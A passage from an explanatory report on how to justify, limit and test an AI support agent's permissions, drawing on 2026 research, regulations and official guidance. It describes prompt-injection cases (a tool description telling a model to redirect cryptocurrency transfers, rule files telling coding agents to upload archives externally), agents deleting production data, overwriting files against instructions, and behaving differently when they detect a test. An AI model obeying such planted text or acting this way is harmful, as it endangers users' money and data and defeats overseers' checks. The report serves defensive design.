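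That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the decisions were easy. In the larger set of 296 servers, a typical server needed about three of the 17 capabilities, so a blank manifest would have matched roughly 80% of the decisions. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the tool left out a needed capability. If the 48 servers also needed about three each, the tool missed around 15% of the capabilities they needed. Bühler and colleagues report that it found 96% of them, but with 23 omissions this would be possible only if each server needed about 12. Still, leaving out a needed capability is safer than granting an unneeded one, because the server stops working and someone notices.

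The researchers also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. They report 80.9% accuracy, but that figure apparently comes from 17 acceptances among 21 settled replies, and about three quarters of the developers never replied. The objections were still useful. One developer wrote that a server should be able to read only the settings it uses, and another wrote that a server didn't need to read files at all.

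A manifest lists what a tool needs to run, but the shop still has to explain why its agent needs the tool. A manifest that lets a refund tool connect to the payment service would permit both the £18 refund on order 4471 and a fraudulent £600 refund on order 5120. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop misuse within the declared limits. In one of their tests, a malicious tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, and the container couldn't prevent this because the transfers used a permitted connection.

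The shop could therefore attach each tool's manifest to the relevant entry as evidence about enforcement. Keeping the written reasons from the drafts would also help reviewers, since the final manifest, as Bühler and colleagues describe it, contains only the description and the list.

### A record for each action

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, justify individual actions instead of lasting permissions. Before an agent can make a high-stakes change, their system creates a "Justification Proof" with five fields. For one refund, it might contain:

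| Field | Refund on order 4471 |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Refund £18 |
| Context at the time of the decision | Payment records show two charges of £18 for one order |
| Policy basis | Version 3 of the double-charge entry |
| Risk assessment | Small amount, but the shop can't take the money back |
| Execution boundary | One refund of £18 to the original card within 30 seconds, after checking again that nobody has refunded it already |

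Several independent evaluators examine the same proof. Most are programs that check things like policy or the current state of the system, but a person can take part in exceptional cases. If enough of them approve, the system issues a temporary credential that can't exceed the boundary in the proof. It then stores the proof, the approvals and the result together. The proof sensibly leaves out the agent's own account of its reasoning, since the written "confession" of PocketOS's agent revealed little about why it deleted the database.

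He and Yu tested the system on 10,000 simulated changes to cloud systems, of which 2,400 were unsafe. It blocked all the unsafe changes or referred them for further review, while a simpler policy check let 336 of them through. He and Yu say this shows that the system enforced the rules they had set, not that those rules would be right elsewhere. The record-keeping results are more relevant to the shop. Auditors could reconstruct 9,991 of the 10,000 decisions from the stored records, but only 2,300 from the ordinary logs of a system with standing permissions. Each decision took 58 milliseconds on average.

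The word "proof" overstates what this record establishes. He and Yu acknowledge that a proof can accurately record the wrong basis for a decision if the context is out of date. Using several evaluators adds little protection if they all rely on the same faulty data. For example, if the payment system records one charge twice by mistake, every evaluator that consults it will approve a refund the customer isn't owed.

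The shop could use both kinds of record. The lasting entry would explain why the agent may issue refunds for double charges, and each proof would record which version of that entry it relied on. An auditor could then find refunds that relied on an expired entry or on none. He and Yu advise against using proofs for routine reading because they add delay, storage and complexity.

### Google DeepMind's account of permissions

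*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on AI agents that pass tasks to one another, recommends standing permissions for routine, reversible work and just-in-time permissions, sometimes with human approval, for high-stakes work. When an agent delegates part of a task, the paper recommends that it pass on narrower permissions than its own (attenuation). The shop has already made similar choices for most of its permissions.

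Their account suggests two additions to the refund entry. The first is a statement of whether the agent may pass the permission to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose "meta-permissions" for this, because an agent may be able to do a task but unable to judge whether another agent is trustworthy. The shop's support agent has no reason to delegate refunds, so the entry should forbid it.

The other addition is a condition for withdrawing the permission immediately. Tomašev and colleagues would cancel an agent's active credentials if its reputation score fell suddenly or a monitoring system detected suspicious behaviour. The shop could suspend automatic refunds when the payment service refuses several requests in an hour. If this condition were too strict, a stranger could stop everyone's refunds, as with AgentCap's trust scores.

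Tomašev and colleagues also recommend writing permission rules as code, so that an organisation can track versions and check the rules before using them. This would help with the common problem of outdated records. For example, a manager might raise the refund limit in the payment software to £200 during a busy week, while the document still lists £100. If the document takes the limit directly from the software's settings, the two will always match. The shop still needs to write down why £100 was the right limit, because the code won't include the reason.

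### Binding rules and official advice

Several laws and standards require parts of this entry, but no rule that applies to an ordinary shop seems to require one exactly like it.

The closest source is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AC-6 allows users "or processes acting on behalf of users" only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An agent is such a process, so AC-6 applies to agents even though it doesn't mention them.

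Another part of the control, AC-6(7), covers regular reviews. According to the reference site myctrl.tools, organisations should check whether the rationale for a privilege is still valid, and take corrective action if they can't confirm the need. They can hardly do that if nobody recorded the rationale. Under AC-2, the catalogue's control on accounts, organisations should also specify each account's privileges and require approval for new accounts. But organisations choose how often to review accounts and privileges, so one could follow the wording and still leave a bad grant in place for a long time.

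US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to most of their systems, and they often turn it into rules of their own, as the U.S. Department of Education did in its *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025). For a private company, the catalogue is advice unless a contract requires it.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation already requires most shops to limit the personal data they use to what is necessary for their purpose, and to be able to demonstrate that they do. This applies more to the permission to read customer records than to the permission to issue refunds.

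The EU's AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A support agent that answers questions about parcels probably doesn't count as high-risk, but it might if it also decided which customers could buy on credit.

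The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, named people responsible for errors, and a record of every permission that one agent passes to another. It says that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

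One of the guidance's invented scenarios closely resembles the shop. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds a scheduling tool from another provider without reviewing its privileges and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the tool, uses permission decisions the agent stored earlier, and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, a company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. The refund entry addresses both mistakes with its expiry date and its list of changes that require a new review.

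The advice, if applied strictly, might rule out the shop's agent because it handles customers' addresses and sends money. The shop would have to argue that its limits make the work low-risk, and for refunds, that argument would depend mainly on the £2,000 figure. The guidance tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but doesn't specify how much money counts as low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the document as general information, so the shop can depart from it, though it should record why.

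Other advice is voluntary too. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before they deploy it. The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. The shop can use the list to check for risks it has missed, but the list is too general for the shop to justify a particular refund limit with it.

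### Keeping the record from becoming paperwork

The six agencies' guidance alone contains more than 100 recommended practices. An organization that wrote a paragraph on each one for every permission would soon start copying old answers into new forms. Managers who approve agents' actions without reading them would probably approve long justifications unread too. The record could then make the organization less safe, because a complete file might convince people that someone had thought about the risk even if no one had.

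NIST's catalogue warns, in its discussion of access-control policies, that "simply restating controls does not constitute an organizational policy or procedure". An entry that reads "the agent has the minimum access needed for refunds, in line with least privilege" only restates the least-privilege control. No one could use the shop's logs to show that the entry is false, because it doesn't specify the minimum or how to recognise an excess.

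The best protection is to require every entry to be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The refund entry meets this test because a single payment without a matching double charge would disprove it. The writer then has to know where such a payment would appear and who would look for it. This makes vague entries harder to write, and an approver can reject one after reading only its last line.

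The observation that would prove an entry wrong has to be one that would appear while the loss was still tolerable. "The agent will issue no more than 10,000 refunds a day" is falsifiable but useless for a shop that normally issues eight, because the shop would be ruined long before the agent exceeded that number. The observation should also test the claim that matters most. For refunds, that is whether the limit is enforced, and for reading customer records, it might be whether one customer's details ever reach another.

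Claims about combinations of permissions are harder to check. One harmful path would disprove the claim that the agent's permissions are acceptable together, but the shop may never find that path even if it exists. The entry should therefore list the combinations someone checked, as the refund entry does, instead of declaring that no combination is dangerous.

The shop can also write fewer full entries. Permission to read tickets in the agent's own queue may need only a few lines, since the limits on email and refunds contain most of the harm. The shop should save the complete form for permissions that could cause serious or irreversible harm, which under its choices so far are refunds, email and access to customer records.

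## How can a justification be tested against what the agent does?

According to the shop's refund entry, a refund with no matching double charge would disprove the justification, but someone still has to look for such a refund. The entry also includes the claim that the agent needs the permission, and a list of past refunds can't show whether that is true.

### Use and need

An agent can use a permission it doesn't need, and it can need a permission it hasn't used yet.

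| | The agent needs it | The agent doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent uses it** | It looks up an order to answer a question about a late parcel | It opens the full customer record on every ticket, although an order number would confirm who is writing |
| **The agent doesn't use it** | It can refund double charges, but nobody has paid twice this month | It can edit customer accounts, but customers can make those changes after logging in |

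A log shows whether the agent used a permission, but the justification depends on whether the agent needs it. Frequent use is weak evidence of need, since models often call a stronger tool when a weaker one would do. If the shop removed every unused permission, it would be right to remove account editing, but it would also remove the agent's ability to refund double payments, and the next customer who paid twice would have to wait for a member of staff.

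The shop therefore needs several kinds of test. Each mainly provides evidence about one of the justification's four claims:

| Test | Claim it mainly tests | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the log with the list of permissions | Necessity | The agent has never used the permission |
| Remove a permission and repeat old tasks | Necessity | The agent does just as well without it |
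| Tighten the limits and measure success and cost | Sufficiency | The agent fails tasks or takes much longer |
| Check sequences of actions against declared rules | Acceptability in combination | Permitted steps add up to something the rules forbid |
| Attempt forbidden operations in a safe copy | Enforcement | A forbidden request succeeds |

### Permissions the agent never uses

The easiest test is for the shop to list the permissions the agent holds, cross out those that appear in a few months of logs, and ask why the agent has the rest. Microsoft and other cloud companies sell software that makes this comparison for cloud accounts.

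The comparison should also cover how the agent uses each permission. The agent may use "read orders" on every ticket but never open an order more than a year old. The shop could then keep the permission but block access to those older orders.

How much does it mean if a permission never appears in the log? Let p be the share of tickets on which the agent uses the permission. If the tickets are independent, the chance of seeing no use in n tickets is

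(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. So after 300 tickets without a use, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the agent uses the permission on fewer than about 1% of tickets. This limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tickets without a use.

A rate of 1% may not be negligible. If the shop answers 200 tickets a day, it still allows for two uses a day.

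The calculation also assumes that the 300 tickets are independent and typical. If 250 of them came from one courier strike, they are closer to a single observation than to 250. The log also can't show which permissions the agent needs for types of ticket that it doesn't contain. Suppose gift returns make up a tenth of December's tickets, and a third of those need a permission that no other ticket needs. The agent would need that permission on about 3% of tickets in December but none in July, so collecting more data in July wouldn't reveal the need.

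The shop should therefore ask what an unused permission is for before deleting it. If someone can name a rare case that needs it, the shop can replace the standing permission with a just-in-time grant. Otherwise, the shop should remove it.

All of this depends on an accurate log. An agent that can edit its own log might erase evidence because a stranger misled it, or while tidying up. In the science-gateway tests, an agent's process deleted 13 hours of results it could reach. The order, email and payment services should therefore write the log themselves and store it where the agent's credentials don't work. They should also record refused requests, since repeated refusals can indicate a missing permission or an attack.

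*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes rules for when an agent may continue to act, and treats a missing log record as an operational failure rather than paperwork to fix later. The shop could apply this by comparing the payment service's list of refunds with the issuer's list of credentials every day. If a refund appears on only one list, automatic refunds should stop until someone finds out why.

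### Repeating tasks without a suspect action

In a removal test, someone takes a permission away and sees whether the agent still completes its tasks. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this to agent skills, which can include scripts as well as written instructions. One real skill, "deep-work", records periods of concentrated work and draws a chart of them. It also includes instructions to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect network settings and command history from the user's computer, though neither is necessary when a user asks for last week's chart.

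SkillScope tests a skill in four steps:

1. It maps the actions in the skill's instructions and code, and a language model picks out those that don't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. For each suspect action, it writes requests that should lead an agent to carry out that action.
3. It runs each request twice in a sealed environment, once with the original skill and once with the suspect action removed or disabled.
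4. A language model compares the two runs and judges whether the second still did what the user wanted.

An action counts as over-privileged for a request if the user didn't authorise it or if the task succeeded without it. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope identified 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the 100 others. When it used a model's opinion about whether each action was necessary instead of paired runs of the task, it identified only 82 and wrongly flagged 25.

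Wu and colleagues then examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and classed 6,590 of them (9.6%) as over-privileged. If SkillScope wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless skills, as it did in the labelled set, about 3,700 of the 6,590 would be false alarms. But the researchers checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand and agreed with about 94% of the flags. The results may differ because the harmless skills in the labelled set were unusually hard to classify, or because the checkers were too ready to agree.

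Deleting the over-privileged actions from the skills left agents able to complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. When each action was instead allowed only for requests that called for it, agents completed all 249. An action that is unnecessary for one request may be essential for another. The support agent, for example, doesn't need to issue refunds to handle a late parcel, but it does to handle a double charge.

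However, SkillScope writes these conditions mostly as instructions for the agent to read, and they did not prevent 54 of the 472 original cases of over-privilege.

### Removing only the permission

SkillScope often changes the agent's instructions as well as what it can do. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the instructions the same and removes only the permission. It tests rule files, documents in a code project that tell coding agents how to work on it. An attacker can add a malicious rule to such a file.

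In Aletheia's main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function. The project's rule file requires the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer first. A language model translates that rule into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the outside computer. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions and once more for each permission, with only that permission removed. Every run starts from the same files. Aletheia then tests whether the renamed function works.

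Let C be the set-up with every requested permission, C⁻ᵖ the set-up without permission p, and A(C) the operations that C allows. Aletheia classes p as unnecessary for the task when

Pass(C) and Pass(C⁻ᵖ) and A(C⁻ᵖ) ⊊ A(C)

The last condition means that removing the permission must reduce what the agent can do. If the support agent held both orders:read and orders:admin, it could still look up orders after losing orders:read, so its success would not show whether it needs to look up orders.

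Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the test and only three of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took about 44 seconds and cost about $0.22. These results are impressive, but every test used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires very little access, so almost anything a malicious rule adds will be unnecessary for the task. Rules would be harder to judge if the task itself involved uploading files or contacting outside services.

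Shi and colleagues also note that if an agent succeeds after a permission is removed, it didn't need that permission on that occasion. One failure doesn't prove need, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time.

Repeating the test helps, but the shop may need many runs. Suppose the agent resolves 95% of tickets with a permission and 90% without it. The shop would need about 430 tickets in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

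Testing permissions one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the agent can use either the order or the customer record to confirm who is writing. It can still do this if the shop removes one of the two permissions, but not if the shop removes both. With six permissions, the shop needs seven runs per ticket to test each removal separately, and 64 to test every combination.

The shop can run fewer tests by removing permissions one at a time and leaving each one out if the agent succeeds without it. It ends up with a grant from which it can't remove anything else without causing failures. But there may be several such minimal grants, and the order of removal determines which one the shop finds.

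### What tighter limits cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what happens to coding agents under the kinds of restriction that companies commonly use. Their test, Boundary-Bench, has three levels:

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Control | Use administrator rights, reach any website and change any file |
| Non-root | The same, but as an ordinary user without administrator rights |
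| Strict | Work as an ordinary user, reach about 205 approved internet domains and change files only in a few folders |

Twelve models, each with the software that runs it as an agent, attempted each of 89 command-line tasks three times at every level.

Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more under the strict policy than under the control, but the balance varied:

| Agent's model | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
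|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Part of the loss was unavoidable because the strict policy made seven tasks impossible. Excluding those tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

Davidovich and colleagues could largely predict which other tasks would suffer by checking whether each task's reference solution, a known way to complete it, still worked under the strict policy. For the 50 tasks where it did, the average success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the 32 that needed a new solution, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The shop could make a similar check before it involves the agent by having a member of staff resolve 50 old tickets using only the proposed permissions and noting where that person gets stuck.

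A restriction can raise an agent's costs without lowering its success rate. On one software-building task, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 84% of the time under both the control and the strict policy, but its median cost nearly tripled under the strict policy because it took longer routes around the restrictions, such as building missing tools from scratch. A removal test that recorded only success would have classed the lost access as unnecessary. Removing a dangerous permission might still be right, but the shop should know how much the removal adds to the agent's costs. It should also check the workaround, because an agent that can't look up an order might start asking customers for their card details.

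A badly designed test can make a permission look necessary when it isn't. On one task, the check accepted a tool only if the agent had installed it in one system folder, which the strict policy made read-only. Agents could install it elsewhere and still do the job, but the check counted that as failure. After the researchers corrected the check, the success rate under the strict policy rose from 0% to 80.6%. The shop would make the same mistake if it counted a ticket as resolved only when the agent had opened the customer record.

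At its strict level, Boundary-Bench tightens several restrictions at once, so it can't show which of them caused a failure. The shop could test the whole proposed grant first, and remove permissions one at a time only to investigate the tickets that go wrong.

### Checking behaviour against the declared rules

A justification usually says how the agent will use its permissions as well as which ones it has. For example, the support agent may issue a refund only after the order system has confirmed a double charge on the same order. A program that looks at each request separately can't check this, because it has to remember what happened earlier. The rule is

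refund(e) ⇒ there is an earlier e′ with confirm(e′) and order(e′) = order(e)

where e and e′ are actions in the log. Confirming a double charge on order 4471 doesn't justify a refund on order 5120.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *VIGIL*, a system that checks rules of this kind. A collector outside the agent records its tool calls. A language model translates a skill's written rules into a formal language, and a solver determines whether the agent's proposed action, combined with its earlier ones, would break any of them. If so, VIGIL can block the action before it takes effect.

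The researchers compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 recorded runs. Two of them, Progent and AgentSpec, mainly check individual tool calls. The third was a language model that read the whole record of each run.

| Method | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model reading the whole record | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

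The test favors VIGIL because many of the violations depend on several actions. On AgentDojo, where a single action usually reveals the problem, the language model did about as well as VIGIL.

Li and colleagues also ran agents with real skills from companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Anthropic. In 216 runs, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed that 34 were violations. They replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged the agent's requests, so the violations did no harm.

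Some of these violations were failures by the agent. A Databricks skill requires agents to stop if a required program is missing or out of date, but an agent continued after its version check failed. In another case, an agent overwrote a file despite instructions never to do so. Other problems came from the written rules. NVIDIA's skills set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed job, so an agent kept requesting expensive computing time. NVIDIA acknowledged this problem.

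If the agent breaks a sound rule, the shop needs stronger enforcement, but if the agent follows the rules and still causes trouble, the shop needs to correct the justification.

VIGIL's mistakes also show where this method is weak. In one run, the agent called a script that was supposed to archive a file securely. The script created an unencrypted copy and deleted the original without the required check in between. VIGIL monitored only the call to the script, so it missed the violation. In another run, the written rule covered bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out "bulk" when translating it, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

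The shop should therefore collect logs from the services that carry out the work, and have someone compare each translated rule with the original. Checking the logs can show only whether the agent has kept to the rules so far, so someone also has to test whether it could break them.

### Attempting what the agent must not do

A limit test sends forbidden requests to the software and confirms that they fail. The shop should run most of these tests in a copy of its systems, with invented customers and no real money. The copy must not contain credentials that work on the real systems, because PocketOS lost its production data to an agent working in a test environment.

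Boundary-Bench provides a good model. Before each agent starts, a program checks the restrictions in three ways:

- It attempts each forbidden operation directly.
- It tries to get round the restrictions, for example by starting another program or by using a numerical internet address instead of a name.
- It confirms that permitted operations still work.

If any required check fails, the run doesn't go ahead. The checks on permitted operations matter because a payment service that is switched off would process no forbidden refunds and so appear perfectly secure.

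For refunds, the shop could use these tests:

| Request in the safe copy | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Refund £18 on order 4471 with a valid credential | The service pays |
| Use the same credential again | The service refuses |
| Use a new credential for £18 to request £19 | The service refuses |
| Use a credential for order 4471 on order 5120 | The service refuses |
| Use a valid credential after 31 seconds | The service refuses |
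| Request a sixth £100 refund on the same day | The service refuses |
| Send two £50 requests at once with £50 left in the daily limit | The service pays only one |
| Use an old administrator's token from the agent's computer | The service refuses |

A script should send these requests with the agent's own credentials. If the shop instead asked the agent to attempt a forbidden refund and the agent declined, the shop would learn that the model refused, but not whether the payment service would have blocked the refund.

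Combinations of permissions need their own tests. For Anna's account, a script could try to change her reply address and then email her record to the new address, opening the record either before or after the change. The shop can take these sequences from the diagram of paths it drew when it reviewed the grant.

The live systems may have different settings from the copy, so testers can send the live payment service a harmless request, such as a refund with an invalid credential, to confirm that it also refuses.

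### Rare failures and staged conditions

Ordinary tests rarely include the moments when permissions matter most. A fault that affects one ticket in 10,000 has about a 3% chance of appearing in 300 runs. Zhou and Zhang say that normal runs may never include the timeouts and simultaneous requests that expose coordination failures. They recommend causing these conditions on purpose, then checking both what the agent did and which unauthorised actions remain possible.

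Suppose the payment service sends a refund, but its confirmation gets lost. The agent might ask for another credential and pay the customer twice. Or it might split the refund into two smaller ones, which the service wouldn't recognise as a repeat of the original request. The shop can block the confirmation in the safe copy and check whether the agent still keeps to the limit on the daily total and the rule of one refund per double charge.

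The agent may also behave differently because it is in a test. It could recognise a staged situation from invented names, suspiciously tidy tickets or a customer who never replies, and then act more carefully than usual. Even if it doesn't recognise the test, the environment can change its behaviour. For example, if a stand-in program returns nothing useful, the agent may give up or try something it would never try in the real shop.

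This affects removal tests more than limit tests, because the agent's choices determine the result of a removal test. The shop can make the test more realistic by using real old tickets with the personal details changed. It can also compare the agent's behavior on test and live tickets. If the agent opens the customer record on 5% of test tickets and 30% of live ones, the test results probably don't describe the live agent.

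### Changes that should reopen a justification

A test result can remain accurate and stop being relevant. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes this distinction explicit. A piece of evidence e supports an agent's permissions at time t only if

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. Suppose the shop tested its agent in May and the provider replaced the model in June. The May results are still a true record of the old model, but they no longer justify much about the new one.

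Shajari lists changes to the model, prompt, tools, memory and learned skills as possible reasons to reconsider an agent's permissions. The agent's surroundings can also change, as when a trading agent is approved for certain market conditions and the market then becomes unusually volatile. The agent hasn't changed, but the evidence behind its approval no longer applies. In Shajari's example, the system might reduce the agent's trading limits or require a person's approval until conditions return to normal. Shajari tested the design in a single prototype with a simulated broker, so the general idea is better supported than this system.

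A change needn't reopen everything. The shop can repeat only the tests that it affects:

| Change | Claims to reconsider | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Sufficiency and necessity | Old tickets and removal tests |
| New version of a tool | All four | Old tickets, removal tests, the diagram of paths and limit tests |
| New type of ticket | Sufficiency and necessity | Removal tests that include the new type |
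| New permission or connected agent | Acceptability in combination and enforcement | The diagram of paths and tests of forbidden sequences |
| New settings in the payment service | Sufficiency and enforcement | A permitted refund and every refund limit test |

New versions of tools are easy to overlook. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start sending data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The shop should compare each version's network activity as well as its description. It also needs to track the mix of tickets. For example, it could reopen the justification when a ticket type absent from the tests reaches 1% of the weekly total.

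Zabolotnii's rules also cancel a person's approval when something it was based on changes, much as commit-time authorization does. They block an action if any required check fails or has not been carried out, however well the agent does on the others.

The shop should treat its tests the same way and not combine them into an overall score. An agent that resolves 98% of tickets shouldn't keep its refund permission if the payment service accepts the wrong order number. In Zabolotnii's experiment with constructed coding cases, a weighted score with published example settings let through 56 of 63 actions that should have been blocked. The score did as well as the strict rule only after Zabolotnii tuned it to the cases.

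Even the strict rule can respond only to problems the software detects. In 124 further cases, written by another company's model that had not seen the system, the strict rule let through 35 of 79 faulty actions. A list of changes that reopen a justification has the same weakness, because the shop may never hear that a provider has altered a tool. The refund entry's 90-day expiry date limits how long such a change can go unnoticed.
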